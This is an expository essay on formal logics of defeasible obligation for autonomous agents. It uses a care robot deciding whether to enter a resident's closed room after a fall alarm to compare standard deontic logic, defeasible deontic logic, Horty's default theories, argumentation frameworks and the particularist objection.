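# Formalising defeasible moral reasoning for autonomous agents in a changing world

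## Defeasible obligations and the static-world assumption

A defeasible obligation holds by default but can be overridden by further facts or stronger reasons. Most everyday obligations are defeasible. People ought to keep their appointments and knock before they enter, but nearly everyone who accepts these rules can think of cases in which following them would be wrong. Researchers in deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, try to state exactly what follows from such rules. This matters to anyone who builds an autonomous agent, meaning a robot or program that chooses its own actions, because an agent that works from written rules will sooner or later apply them in a situation that the people who wrote them did not foresee, or on information that is wrong or out of date.

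### Prima facie duties

The classic treatment in moral philosophy is Ross's *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930). Ross imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could, by breaking the appointment, prevent a serious accident or help the people hurt in one. He thought he would plainly be justified in breaking it. A utilitarian would say this is because helping produces more good. Ross rejected that explanation because he would still think he ought to keep the promise if the two acts produced equal good, whereas on the utilitarian account the promise should make no difference. Kant's view, that the duty to keep promises has no exception for relieving distress, also fails, because it cannot explain why he should ever go to the accident.

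On Ross's own account, the promise and the distress each give rise to a prima facie duty. An act has this status because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and the status means that the act would be a duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Whether it is a duty proper depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Ross listed duties of fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence and self-improvement, and added a duty not to injure others, which he took to be more stringent than the duty to do them good. He did not claim that the list was complete.

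He also apologised for the phrase "prima facie", because it suggests an appearance that a closer look might dispel, whereas he meant an objective feature of the situation. Someone who breaks a promise in order to help at an accident still has a reason to keep it, but the reason to help is stronger. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their collection on deontic logic and computer science, McNamara and Prakken note that logics of defeasible reasoning have been especially useful for modelling Ross's notions, with an actual obligation understood as a prima facie obligation that nothing overrides.

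Ross's account of how we reach a verdict fits less well with that programme. He denied that any principle leads from the prima facie duties to the verdict in a particular case, and compared the verdict to a judgement about the beauty of a poem. He thought that promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A logic that ranks rules once and for all replaces this weighing, which Ross considered essential, with a fixed order. That may be harmless if the agent's job is narrow enough.

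### A care robot at a closed door

Suppose a care robot stands in the corridor of a residential home, outside a resident's closed door. It has one rule for forming beliefs and two for forming obligations. The double arrow means "if this, then normally that", so every rule allows exceptions.

- Belief rule: the alarm sounds ⇒ the resident has fallen.
- r1: the door is closed ⇒ the robot ought not to enter.
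- r2: the resident has fallen ⇒ the robot ought to enter.
- Priority: r2 beats r1.

"Has fallen" here means the resident is on the floor and has not got up. The story has three moments, the last of which has two versions. The robot is still in the corridor in all of them.

| Moment | News | Belief about the resident | Obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Door closed, no alarm | No sign of a fall | Stay out |
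| t1 | The alarm sounds | On the floor | Enter |
| t2(a) | Nobody ever fell | Was never on the floor | Stay out |
| t2(b) | The resident has got up | Was on the floor, now up | Stay out |

The last two rows end in the same instruction but differ in what they imply about the past. If the robot delayed in the corridor between t1 and t2, somebody was lying on the floor during the delay in version (b) but not in version (a). Whether the robot failed in an obligation in version (a) depends on whether obligations are determined by the available evidence or by the facts. Ross observed that many people would call an act right if the available evidence gives the agent reason to think it a duty. He disagreed, holding that the right act is the one an omniscient agent would see to be the duty, and that someone who acts on misleading evidence does the wrong act but doesn't deserve blame for it. On Ross's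 view, the obligation the robot derives at t1 is an estimate, which turns out to be false in (a) and true in (b). On the view he rejected, the obligation was real in both. A designer who wants the robot's log to distinguish failures from false alarms has to choose between these views. The two versions also call for different operations on the robot's beliefs, known as revision and update, which have their own literature.

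Ordinary deductive logic cannot model the robot's reasoning in this table. Logicians write Γ ⊢ p when the conclusion p follows from the set of premises Γ. An inference relation is monotonic if Γ ⊢ p implies Γ ∪ {q} ⊢ p for any further premise q. Classical logic is monotonic because a valid conclusion is true in every situation in which the premises are true, and an extra premise cannot add situations to that set. In a non-monotonic logic, adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

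Between t0 and t1 the robot keeps all its information, including the fact that the door is still closed. It gains one fact, the alarm, and must withdraw the conclusion that it ought to stay out. At t2(a) new information again forces a withdrawal, this time starting with a belief. The robot learns that nobody fell, so it gives up a belief based on the alarm and, as a result, the obligation to enter.

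### The ideal-worlds reading of "ought"

The benchmark system in the field is standard deontic logic, which grew out of a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. It is monotonic, and it has a second feature that makes things worse for the robot. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic*, every possible world has a set of acceptable worlds, those in which everything obligatory in the first world comes true. The formula Op, "it ought to be that p", is true in a world exactly when p is true in all the worlds acceptable to it. The set is never empty. Two axioms do most of the work:

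- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

By axiom K, if p and p → q are both obligatory, then q is obligatory too. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, and it holds because at least one world is acceptable. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, both would have to be true in that world, which is impossible.

Let e stand for "the robot enters" and f for "the resident has fallen". The door stays closed throughout, so r1 reduces to O¬e, and the obvious way to write r2 is f → Oe. When the robot learns f, it can derive Oe. By D, Oe implies ¬O¬e, which contradicts O¬e. In classical logic, every formula follows from a contradiction, so the robot can also derive an obligation to lock the resident in.

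The problem arises even before the alarm. O¬e and D together imply ¬Oe, which with f → Oe implies ¬f. The robot can therefore prove from its two norms alone that nobody has fallen.

A designer might put the whole conditional inside the operator instead, as O(f → e). This is consistent with O¬e and with f. But the two norms now entail O¬f, that it ought to be that the resident has not fallen, and the fact f adds nothing to what the robot can derive about its duties. In every acceptable world the resident is on her feet and the robot is in the corridor. In the actual world she is on the floor, and the robot's only instruction about the door is still to stay out. (Chisholm's puzzle, about duties that arise when someone breaks another duty, turns on the same gap between the ideal worlds and the actual one.)

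Another repair replaces Op with a two-place operator O(p/q), which means "it ought to be that p, given q". On a well-known semantics, O(p/q) is true when p holds in the best of the worlds in which q holds. If c means "the door is closed", the robot can accept both O(¬e/c) and O(e/c ∧ f), because the best closed-door worlds contain no fall, and the robot is inside in the best closed-door worlds that do contain one. This semantics gives up the principle that an obligation survives any strengthening of its condition. McNamara and Prakken illustrate why one would want to give it up with an example in which I should let you use my salt shaker if you ask, but not if you ask and I know there is poison in it. However, O(e/c ∧ f) and c ∧ f together no longer yield a plain Oe, so the robot lacks a rule for acting on the conditional even though the conditional is correct.

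Dropping only D would not help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two conflicts. In the first, someone has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones, and neither promise need outrank the other. In the second, someone has a lunch appointment and a choking child, and everybody agrees that the obligation to the child overrides the appointment. A logic that merely tolerated conflicts would treat the two cases alike. The robot's case is like the second, and standard deontic logic has no mechanism for letting one obligation override another.

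### Defeated, violated, fulfilled, repealed

At t1 the obligation to stay out stops guiding the robot because a stronger one overrides it. An obligation can also drop out of an agent's deliberation in other ways, and a system that confuses one way with another will make mistakes later. Each case below uses r1 as its example.

If the alarm sounds, r1 is defeated and does not bind, so the robot can go in without breaching it. The closed door is still a reason to stay out, though, and r1 binds again as soon as the alarm proves false or the resident gets up.

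If there is no alarm, r1 binds, and the robot violates it by going in. The robot cannot undo the entry, but a violation usually creates new obligations, such as leaving at once and telling the staff.

If the robot waits until the resident opens the door, it has fulfilled the obligation, and nothing remains to be done or made good.

Finally, the resident may tell the staff that the robot can come in at any time, and the staff may repeal the obligation by deleting r1. After a repeal, the obligation returns only if somebody reinstates it, regardless of any facts about doors or alarms.

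Standard deontic logic has formulas for the fulfilment (Op ∧ p) and violation (Op ∧ ¬p) of an obligation, but none for its defeat. If the robot keeps O¬e among its premises, axiom D rules out the obligation that overrode it. If the robot drops O¬e, the premises no longer show that there was an obligation to override. The logic has no formula for repeal either, because repeal changes the set of norms, whereas the formulas describe what is obligatory under a given set.

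Whether an obligation has been fulfilled can depend on how it is worded. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone takes your book back to the library for you. Your obligation seems to be fulfilled, yet if p stands for "you bring it about that the book is back", the formula for violation is true. The same problem arises for the care robot at t2(b), when the resident gets up unaided. If the obligation was to enter the room, nobody has fulfilled it and the reason for it has lapsed, but if it was that the resident should not be left on the floor, the resident has met it. The wording of r2 determines which obligation applies, and a designer who wrote "enter" because entering is easy to check may not have noticed making a choice.

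### Five things a static reasoner takes for granted

Ranked rules can separate binding obligations from defeated ones at a single moment. The difficulties at t2 come instead from what a reasoner takes for granted about its inputs. "Static-world assumption" is a label used here for convenience, not an established term, and its division into five parts is provisional.

1. The facts are complete and correct. The robot's record settles every question on which its rules depend, including whether the resident is on the floor.
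2. The facts stay true while the agent deliberates and acts. A resident who is down when the robot starts planning is still down when it reaches the bed.
3. Events neither create nor discharge obligations. Nobody asks the robot to come back at six, and no nurse gets to the room first.
4. The norms and their ranking are fixed, although some encodings let a change of context switch rules on and off.
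5. Perception delivers exactly the facts that the rules mention. The input is the sentence "the resident has fallen", where a real robot would get a thud and a reading from a pressure mat.

The assumption that facts are correct fails at t2(a), where the alarm is false, and the assumption that they are stable fails at t2(b), where the resident gets up. Under the example's belief rule, the robot already has to infer "has fallen" from an alarm rather than perceive it directly.

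*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for choosing plans by ranked values, intended for robots. For ease of exposition, it covers only a single agent with "deterministic sequential actions in a known environment". A planning problem in this framework has three parts. The initial state specifies whether each atomic statement is true. The action theory gives the conditions under which each action makes a statement true or false, and whatever an action does not affect stays as it was. (The difficulty of stating compactly what an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem.) The value base is a sequence of sets of values, with the most important set first, and each value is a formula in a temporal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

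The initial state is known and every action has exactly one outcome, so each plan generates exactly one history, and it is clear which values that history satisfies. Two plans are compared on the most important set of values on which they differ. In one version of the test, the better plan satisfies every value in that set that the other does and at least one more; in a second version, it only has to satisfy a greater number.

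The care robot fits this scheme easily enough. The top set contains "whenever the resident is down, the robot is in the room then or later", and the next set contains "the robot never goes through the closed door". If the initial state includes a fall, plans that enter the room rank higher on the top set. If it does not, every plan satisfies the top value, and plans that stay out rank higher on the lower set. The method therefore handles defeat while keeping the defeated value in the base for the next problem.

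The framework cannot represent what happens at t2. A false alarm means that the initial state was wrong. A resident who gets up unaided is a change that the robot did not cause, so it cannot occur in any history that the action theory generates. The robot would have to stop, set up a new problem and plan again, and the definition of a planning problem contains no rule for when to do that. The framework handles obligations created by events better than the label "static" suggests. Its temporal language can easily express a duty to make a delivery once a request has come in. But in a known environment the request has to be there at the start or result from something the robot does.

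Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, relaxed different parts of the assumption. Their example is a hospital robot with three patients in separate rooms, any of whom may call at any time. The robot does not learn what a call is for and has only a probability for each possible task, from fetching water to resuscitation. Its knowledge of the current facts is therefore incomplete by design, and its surroundings need not be deterministic. Baum and colleagues still assumed that a finite number of variables fully specifies the robot's world. For simplicity, they also gave it the same options in every state (answer a request, or recharge), and they took a ranked set of moral principles as given. They left uncertainty that known probabilities cannot capture to later work. Their principles are objective in Ross's sense, meaning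 that they determine what ought to be done regardless of what the robot knows.

Two papers are too few to show how common the static-world assumption is, and both are open about their simplifications. They do show that a formalism can drop one part of the assumption and keep another. A robot can be ignorant of some facts and still have norms that cannot be revised, and a formalism with a rich language for duties over time can still assume that the initial state is known with certainty.

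### Why nobody can list the exceptions in advance

If the world has finitely many variables and the designer knows them all, the designer could write every exception into the rules and go back to ordinary logic. Then r1 would become (c ∧ ¬f) → O¬e, meaning that if the door is closed and the resident has not fallen, the robot ought not to enter. This is consistent with f → Oe and gives the right answer at t1.

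A strict rule with built-in exceptions yields no conclusion at t0. The robot must establish ¬f before it can derive O¬e, and a silent alarm does not establish ¬f. Such a rule applies only after the agent has excluded every exception, whereas a default rule applies until the agent finds one.

The gap widens as the list grows, and the list grows quickly. The staff may be testing the alarm, a physiotherapist may be teaching the resident how to get up from the floor, or a nurse may already be inside washing someone who would want privacy. These exceptions have exceptions too, since a resident can really fall during an alarm test. If n yes-or-no circumstances can each affect the verdict and can interact, there are 2ⁿ combinations to consider, which is more than a million for twenty circumstances. Nobody can write down all the conditions that would have to hold for a practical rule to give the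 right result, a general difficulty that the computer scientist John McCarthy named the qualification problem.

A computer can easily store a million rows, but somebody still has to supply the verdict in each one, and the table covers only circumstances that have a variable. If nobody thought of the physiotherapist, no variable represents her visit, and the robot cannot record that she is there. Baum and colleagues' robot can represent uncertainty about the value of a variable, but not about whether it has the right variables.

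Ross had reached a similar view about people. He wrote that we are never certain that an act has no further characteristic that counts for or against it. Over time, the act will probably contribute to good or evil for many people, which gives it a prima facie rightness or wrongness that we know nothing about. He concluded that we are more likely to do our duty if we reflect on the features we can see than if we act without reflection, and that we must be content with this greater likelihood.

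Default rules do not solve the qualification problem. A robot with r2 and a sensitive alarm will still walk in on the physiotherapy session the first time. But default rules let the robot act on limited information at t0 and t1, and they let the designer add a rule for the physiotherapist later without rewriting r2. Some of the robot's conclusions will be wrong when it acts on them, so it needs a way to retract them.

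## Rules, exceptions and priorities

An agent can retract a conclusion cleanly only if it has kept track of the rules and facts behind it. Rule-based logics make this easy because they treat a norm as a rule of inference that leads from facts to an obligation. They also restore factual detachment, which was lost with the two-place operator O(p/q). Factual detachment is the inference from a conditional obligation, and the fact that its condition holds, to a plain obligation. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* combines deontic logic with Donald Nute's defeasible logic and allows this inference only defeasibly, so a further fact can block it.

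Defeasible deontic logic, which also goes back to Nute, and the philosopher John Horty's default theories both work this way. The two approaches give the care robot the same instructions as each other at both t0 and t1, but they diverge if the designer forgets to specify that r2 beats r1.

### Facts, rules and defeaters

A theory in Nute's style consists of facts, three kinds of rules, and a priority relation between rules, called the superiority relation. Dennis and Perea del Olmo, in *A Defeasible Logic Implementation of Ethical Reasoning*, illustrate these parts with a whale named Charly. "Whales are mammals" is a strict rule, which has no exceptions. "Mammals generally live on dry land" is a defeasible rule. "Whales do not live on dry land" is a defeater, a rule that can block a conclusion but cannot establish one, though it could have been written as a defeasible rule instead. Since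 Charly is a whale, Charly is a mammal. The defeater has priority over the rule about where mammals live, so we cannot conclude that Charly lives on dry land, or that Charly lives anywhere else.

The care robot's three rules are all defeasible, but a defeater suits one of the exceptions they leave out. Suppose the staff sometimes test the alarm. A test is a reason not to infer a fall from the alarm, but it is not evidence that nobody has fallen. The designer can write this as "alarm test ⤳ not fallen", where the wavy arrow marks a defeater. During a test, the robot then draws no conclusion about whether the resident has fallen, so it cannot apply r2, and r1 keeps it in the corridor. If the resident does fall during the test, the robot will leave her there, a risk the designer accepts by adding the defeater.

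Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, use separate belief rules and obligation rules in the same theory. A belief rule yields a plain statement, such as "the resident has fallen", and an obligation rule yields a statement prefixed with O. The plain statement can be a condition of an obligation rule. The robot needs this because it first infers from the alarm that the resident has fallen, then infers its duty from the fall.

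### The proof condition for an obligation

The central definition specifies when an agent may conclude Oq, meaning that q is obligatory. The version below follows *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012), with one simplification. Here a plain condition of a rule may be either a given fact or something the agent has inferred with a belief rule, whereas the 2012 system requires every such condition to be a given fact.

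The agent may conclude Oq at once if Oq is among the facts. Otherwise it has to check three things:

1. The facts do not already settle the matter the other way. That is, they do not include that ¬q is obligatory, that ¬q is permitted, or that q is not obligatory.
2. At least one obligation rule for q is applicable, which means that all its conditions hold.
3. Every rule for ¬q is either discarded, because one of its conditions fails, or weaker than some applicable rule for q.

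For a condition to fail, the agent only has to show that it cannot derive the condition, rather than prove its negation. This is how defeasible logic avoids the problem that strict rules with built-in exceptions had at t0.

At t0, the only fact is that the door is closed. Rule r1 is applicable and supports "ought not to enter". The only opposing rule, r2, requires a fall, which the robot can infer only from an alarm. There is no alarm, so the robot discards r2 and concludes that it ought not to enter.

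At t1, the alarm is a second fact. The robot infers that the resident has fallen, so r2 becomes applicable. The opposing rule r1 is also applicable, but r2 is stronger, so the robot derives "ought to enter". When the robot tries to derive "ought not to enter" again, it fails, because r2 now opposes that conclusion and no rule supporting it is stronger than r2. The robot has withdrawn its earlier conclusion without deleting or editing r1.

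An opposing rule can be beaten by any stronger rule for the same conclusion, not only by the rule that started the argument. Suppose that there is also smoke in the room, which is a reason to enter, and that a nurse is washing the resident, which is a reason to stay out. The designer has ranked the fall above the closed door and the smoke above the washing, but has not compared the fall with the washing or the smoke with the door. Neither reason to enter beats both reasons to stay out, but the fall beats the closed door and the smoke beats the washing, so the robot goes in. Governatori and colleagues describe rules that combine in this way as a team.

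If the facts contain no contradictory obligations or permissions and the priorities contain no cycle, the agent can never derive both Oq and O¬q. Suppose it could derive both from its rules. Then every applicable rule for q would have a stronger applicable rule against it, and every applicable rule against q would have a stronger one for it. Since the set of rules is finite, moving repeatedly to a stronger rule would eventually lead back to one already visited, so the priorities would contain a cycle. If a designer does create a cycle, by ranking r2 above r1 in one file and r1 above r2 in another, the robot derives both that it ought to enter and that it ought not to.

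### Strong and weak permission

Many deontic logicians long held that an act is permitted exactly when there is no obligation not to do it. Governatori and colleagues call this weak permission. An act is strongly permitted if an explicit norm permits it. They argue that a logic for rules with exceptions needs both kinds of permission, because people often write exceptions as permissions. For example, a sign at a building site may forbid entry but add that authorised staff may go in.

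When an exception only permits an action, it would be a mistake to encode it as an obligation. In an example from the 2012 paper, a rule forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the designer encodes the sign as "sign ⇒ ought to make a U-turn" and gives it priority, every driver who sees the sign must make a U-turn. It would be better to use a defeater, which only blocks the prohibition, or a permissive rule with priority, which also yields the explicit conclusion that the driver may turn.

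Suppose a resident invites the care robot in to collect laundry. The rule "invited ⇒ may enter", ranked above r1, removes the duty to stay out without creating a duty to go in. If the designer adds the rule but forgets to rank it, the two rules block each other because neither outranks the other. The robot then has only a weak permission to enter, the kind it has for every act that its norms do not forbid. Two permissions never clash in this way, so the robot can have explicit permission both to enter and to stay out.

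A robot that acts on weak permission may do anything its designers failed to forbid, while one that waits for strong permission can't perform harmless acts they failed to foresee. Nobody can list all the relevant circumstances in advance, so both failures will happen, and the designers have to decide which is worse for each kind of act. A robot probably needs strong permission to enter a private room, but not to move out of somebody's way in a corridor.

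### Computing the conclusions

Governatori and colleagues prove that the 2012 logic has linear complexity, so the time needed to work out everything obligatory and permitted grows in proportion to the size of the theory. Its rules are deliberately limited to simple statements and their negations, so the program never has to reason by cases from an "either … or". This speed is one reason defeasible logic appeals to people who build robots and compliance software, which have limited time to reason.

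Dennis and Perea del Olmo wrote their version in the logic programming language Prolog and tried it on two cases. One concerns the rules on vaccination and masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Everybody ought to get vaccinated, except people with a medical reason against the vaccine. An unvaccinated person ought not to go to work or to the pub, but a defeater lifts the work ban for key workers. The program concluded that Ms C., an unvaccinated key worker with a medical exemption, ought to wear a mask and ought not to go to the pub. Ms L., who is unvaccinated and has neither exemption, has the same obligations and also ought to get vaccinated and stay away from work. The rule writers could add each exemption as a separate line without changing the rule it qualifies, which Dennis and Perea del Olmo consider especially useful when guidance changes quickly.

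Their medical case is harder. Mrs A., who is 88, has severe anaemia and may have a bleed that will kill her without treatment, which she refuses. Under one rule, anaemia implies that a patient is not in her right mind, and under another, this implies that her refusal doesn't count. A living will restores the presumption that she is competent. Dennis and Perea del Olmo report that the program recommended treating her and consulting her next of kin when she refused without a living will, but recommended nothing when she had one.

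The designers' printed proof conditions give a different answer to the simple refusal. The refusal is entered as a fact, which no defeasible rule can overturn, so the defeater that protects refusals is applicable. That defeater outranks the rules for treatment, so the doctor should have no obligation to treat. The designers ranked the rule about incompetence above the defeater, but under their definition a priority matters only between rules with opposite conclusions. The incompetence rule concerns whether the patient has refused, while the defeater concerns whether to treat her. Presumably the program handles the refusal in some other way. The mismatch is easy to overlook, but it determines whether the doctor overrides the patient's refusal.

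More recent implementations use answer-set programming. The programmer writes rules, and a solver returns answer sets, each of which is a minimal collection of statements that satisfies all the rules it activates. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic*, Governatori (2024) wrote the logic as a meta-program and tested its speed on a recent set of benchmarks. The meta-program encodes the proof conditions and takes the norms as data, so the designer can change a norm without changing the reasoner.

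The code repository *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)* offers two variants of the logic, ambiguity blocking and ambiguity propagating. Suppose that the care robot hears the alarm while a pressure mat on the bedroom floor registers nothing, which suggests that nobody has fallen. If neither piece of evidence has priority, the robot cannot conclude that the resident has fallen. In the blocking variant, the robot then discards r2, which leaves r1 unopposed, and concludes that it ought to stay out. In the propagating variant, the unresolved evidence of a fall is enough for r2 to still oppose r1, so the robot reaches no conclusion about the door. The proof condition given above is the blocking one, which lets a robot derive a definite duty from tied evidence. Where the possible harm is serious, a designer should probably prefer the propagating variant.

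Other researchers have encoded norms directly in answer-set programs, without defeasible logic in between. In *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), obligations are global constraints, so any answer set that contains a norm's condition must also contain the required act. If the designer encoded r1 and r2 this way unchanged, no answer set would exist at t1. Answer-set programs can express exceptions, so the designer could add "unless there is reason to believe in a fall" to r1, but would then have to revise r1 for each new exception. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) uses constraints that an answer set may break for a penalty. The solver finds the answer set with the lowest total penalty, treating breaches at higher levels as more important. If r2 is at a higher level than r1, the solver selects the answer set in which the robot enters.

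### Horty's default theories

Horty set out a theory based on reasons in his 2007 paper *Reasons as Defaults* and developed it in a 2012 book with the same title. A default such as r2 links a premise, that the resident has fallen, to a conclusion, that the robot is to enter. When the default is triggered, its premise is a reason for its conclusion. An agent's verdict depends on which defaults it reasons with, and the theory defines which sets of defaults it may use.

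Let W be the facts and S a set of defaults that the agent is considering. Horty calls S a scenario. Relative to S, a default is

- triggered if its premise follows from W together with the conclusions of the defaults in S;
- conflicted if the negation of its conclusion follows from W together with those conclusions;
- defeated if some triggered default with higher priority has a conclusion that, given W, contradicts its own.

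A default is binding in a set of defaults S if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. S is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. An agent that reasons with a stable set accepts all and only the reasons that are good by its own standards.

Let r0 denote the belief rule about the alarm. At t0, the set containing only r1 is stable, because the closed door triggers r1 and no other default is triggered. The empty set is not stable, because r1 is binding in it but missing from it.

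At t1, the set {r0, r2} is stable. It implies that the resident has fallen and that the robot is to enter, so all three defaults are triggered. But r1 conflicts with the conclusion of r2, and it is also defeated because r2 has priority. That leaves r0 and r2. The set {r0, r1} is not stable, because r0 establishes the fall, which triggers r2, and r2 defeats r1. So {r0, r2} is the only stable set, and the robot ought to enter.

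It matters that the definitions test whole sets. A robot that applied each default as soon as its premise was available would do worse. The closed door triggers r1 immediately, but the robot can't apply r2 until it has applied r0, and by then it would already be committed to staying out.

Stability alone allows some circular reasoning. For example, a set containing the default "if the resident has fallen, the resident has fallen" supplies the premise that triggers this default, so the set is stable even if no alarm has sounded. Horty therefore also requires that the agent be able to build up the set step by step from the facts. In defeasible logic, by contrast, the agent can neither derive the conclusion of such a loop nor show that it is underivable.

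Horty's theory is more expressive than defeasible deontic logic but takes more computation, though the difference hardly matters for three rules about a door. The premises and conclusions of defaults can be any formulas of classical logic, including disjunctions, so checking for conflict means checking what follows from them. Even without priorities, deciding whether some acceptable set supports a given conclusion is in general harder than the satisfiability problem, the standard example of a problem with no known efficient solution.

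In the definitions so far, the designer fixes the priorities in advance. The more ambitious part of *Reasons as Defaults* treats the priorities as conclusions of default reasoning too. Each default gets a name, so that a default can have a conclusion such as "r2 has priority over r1". A scenario then generates its own priorities, and the agent uses them to judge that scenario.

For example, suppose that nobody has ranked r1 and r2 directly. The home's privacy policy is a reason to rank the closed door first, and a care regulation is a reason to rank the fall first. The robot also knows that regulations outrank house policies. It can then argue that the regulation defeats the policy, that r2 therefore has priority over r1, and that it ought to enter. The opposing argument fails because it relies on the defeated policy. Other reasons for a priority might be that one rule is more specific than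 another, or that one instruction came later. In Governatori and colleagues' system, by contrast, the designer supplies the priority relation and the agent cannot question it.

### A conflict that no priority settles

Now suppose the designer specifies no priority and no reasons for one. The fall is certain, the door is closed, and r1 and r2 are equally strong.

In defeasible deontic logic, the robot derives neither obligation because both rules apply, they conflict, and neither is stronger. The 2012 paper gives an example with the same structure, in which one rule bans vehicles from a park and another requires emergency vehicles to enter. Entering and staying out are both weakly permitted.

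In Horty's theory, there are two stable sets, {r0, r1} and {r0, r2}. *Reasons as Defaults*, a review of Horty's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives a well-known example. Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. If one of these defaults has priority, a single set of conclusions remains. Otherwise there are two, which the agent can read credulously or cautiously. On a credulous reading, the robot ought to do whatever at least one set supports, so it ought to enter and it ought to stay out. It doesn't follow that it ought to do both, because no single set supports that. On a cautious reading, the robot ought to do only what both sets support, which includes neither entering nor staying out.

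Either way, the robot cannot abstain. It is already in the corridor, so doing nothing complies with r1 and leaves r2 unmet. A control program that moves the robot only when it has derived an obligation will therefore always leave the door closed in this conflict, although nobody decided that privacy should take priority over responding to a fall.

The sceptical answer is also dangerous because the robot can mistake a conflict between norms for freedom to choose. If no norm mentions the colour of the robot's status light, blue and green are both weakly permitted. At the door, entering and staying out are also both weakly permitted, but only because two serious norms block each other. In *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, Governatori and Mullins single out the question of whether a logic should derive permissions from conflicting norms at all, and they look for an answer that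 suits legal settings. For a robot, a practical remedy is to keep the failed proofs. If an obligation fails because no applicable rule supports it, the robot is free to choose. If it fails because of an opposing rule that nothing defeats, the robot has found a gap in its priorities and should call a nurse.

Horty's answer shows the conflict and the reasons on each side, which the nurse would want to know. It doesn't choose between them. A robot that picked one of the two sets at random could cite a norm for whatever it did, but nobody could predict what it would do at the next closed door.

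The two theories can also disagree about an obligation that follows from both sides of the conflict. Suppose we add two rules, one requiring the robot to alert the staff if it is to enter and the other requiring it to alert the staff if it is to stay out. Both of Horty's sets then support alerting the staff, so the robot ought to do it even on the cautious reading. In defeasible deontic logic, the robot has derived neither obligation about the door, so neither new rule is applicable and it does not alert the staff. Logicians disagree about whether it is safe in general to accept conclusions that two incompatible arguments share, but in this case it seems clearly right.

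Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, argue that credulity is necessary for reasoning about norms, because a sceptical agent rules out viable obligations too early. Their system gives every proof step a record of what the agent must and must not be able to derive for the step to count. One of their examples is the Jewish norm that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing verses of scripture. The record lists the night-time exception as something the agent must not be able to derive. If the designer likewise records the fall as an exception to r1, the robot has no conflict at t1 and ought to enter.

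The case of alerting the staff supports their complaint about scepticism, but it doesn't show that an agent should be credulous, since the cautious reading of Horty's theory also handles it. When two obligations really conflict, a credulous robot can't fulfil both, so it still needs a way to choose between them. In Piazza and Sabatini's version of default logic, a new default also never removes a conclusion that the agent could already reach credulously. If r1 did not list the fall as an exception, adding r2 would give the robot a reason to enter but would not remove its obligation to stay out. The designer would have to edit r1, which would be unnecessary with priorities.

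Formal argumentation can also produce both the sceptical and the credulous answers from a single theory, which consists of arguments and a relation of attack between them. At t1 without a priority, the robot has the arguments "the door is closed, so stay out" and "the alarm sounded, so the resident has fallen, so enter", and each attacks the other. An agent that accepts only arguments it can defend without taking sides accepts neither. An agent that looks for the largest sets of arguments it can defend finds two, one for each argument. With the priority, only the attack by the argument for entering succeeds, so both agents accept only that argument. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A deontic argumentation framework based on deontic defeasible logic*, built such a framework on the rules described above.

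van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, uses argumentation mainly for explanation. People who are subject to a norm may not understand why it applies, or may reject the reasons they hear, and a map of arguments and attacks gives them something to dispute. A resident who asks why the robot came in can learn that the alarm outranked her closed door, and can reply that the staff were testing the alarm. This seems a better reason to adopt argumentation than any difference in the verdicts.

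### The particularist objection

All these systems assume that a designer can write down how a consideration counts. Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, deny that moral judgement depends on a suitable supply of principles. McKeever and Ridge (*Turning on Default Reasons*, 2007) say that particularists rest their case mainly on holism about reasons, the thesis that a consideration can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another.

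Suppose a sociable resident leaves her door open all day and has agreed with the staff that she will close it when she wants somebody to come in. Her closed door is then a reason to enter, and there is no opposing reason to stay out. A priority cannot capture this, because it would still treat the closed door as a reason to stay out, only one that is outweighed.

Horty's reply uses a further kind of default, which excludes another default from consideration. The designer adds one default by which the agreement takes r1 out of play, and another by which a closed door, given the agreement, is a reason to enter. In this resident's corridor, r1 is no longer triggered, so her closed door is no reason at all to stay out. In every other corridor, it still is. The stock of defaults is the same throughout, and yet the closed door counts in opposite directions. Holism is therefore compatible with a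 finite set of general rules, and the argument from holism to particularism has a gap in it. (The alarm test works in a similar way, since it removes the support that the alarm gives to the belief in a fall and supplies no evidence against a fall.)

This reply is convincing, but it shows only that some finite set of rules could reproduce the variation, not that any particular set is adequate. The robot will misread the sociable resident's door until somebody tells it about the agreement, and a particularist will expect that there will always be more such arrangements. A designer can answer that the robot works in one building with forty residents and does not need a complete morality. That answer is reasonable, provided somebody notices when the rules fail.

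Particularists also face a difficulty, because if anything can be a reason in a suitable context, there seems to be no deep difference between pain and the colour of a shoelace. McKeever and Ridge call this flattening the moral landscape. Some particularists respond that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not, but McKeever and Ridge argue that nearly every way of drawing this distinction is implausible or fails to remove the difficulty. Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, had already examined whether particularists are entitled to default reasons.

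Logics of defaults also treat sensible and arbitrary rules alike. A default that tells the robot to enter when someone's shoelaces are red is as well formed as r2, and the robot will act on it in the same way. The logic determines what follows from a set of defaults, but someone who understands the situations they cover has to choose them. This is harmless while people write the rules by hand, but it matters more when a program learns them, as in some work that uses Horty's theory to guide reinforcement learning.

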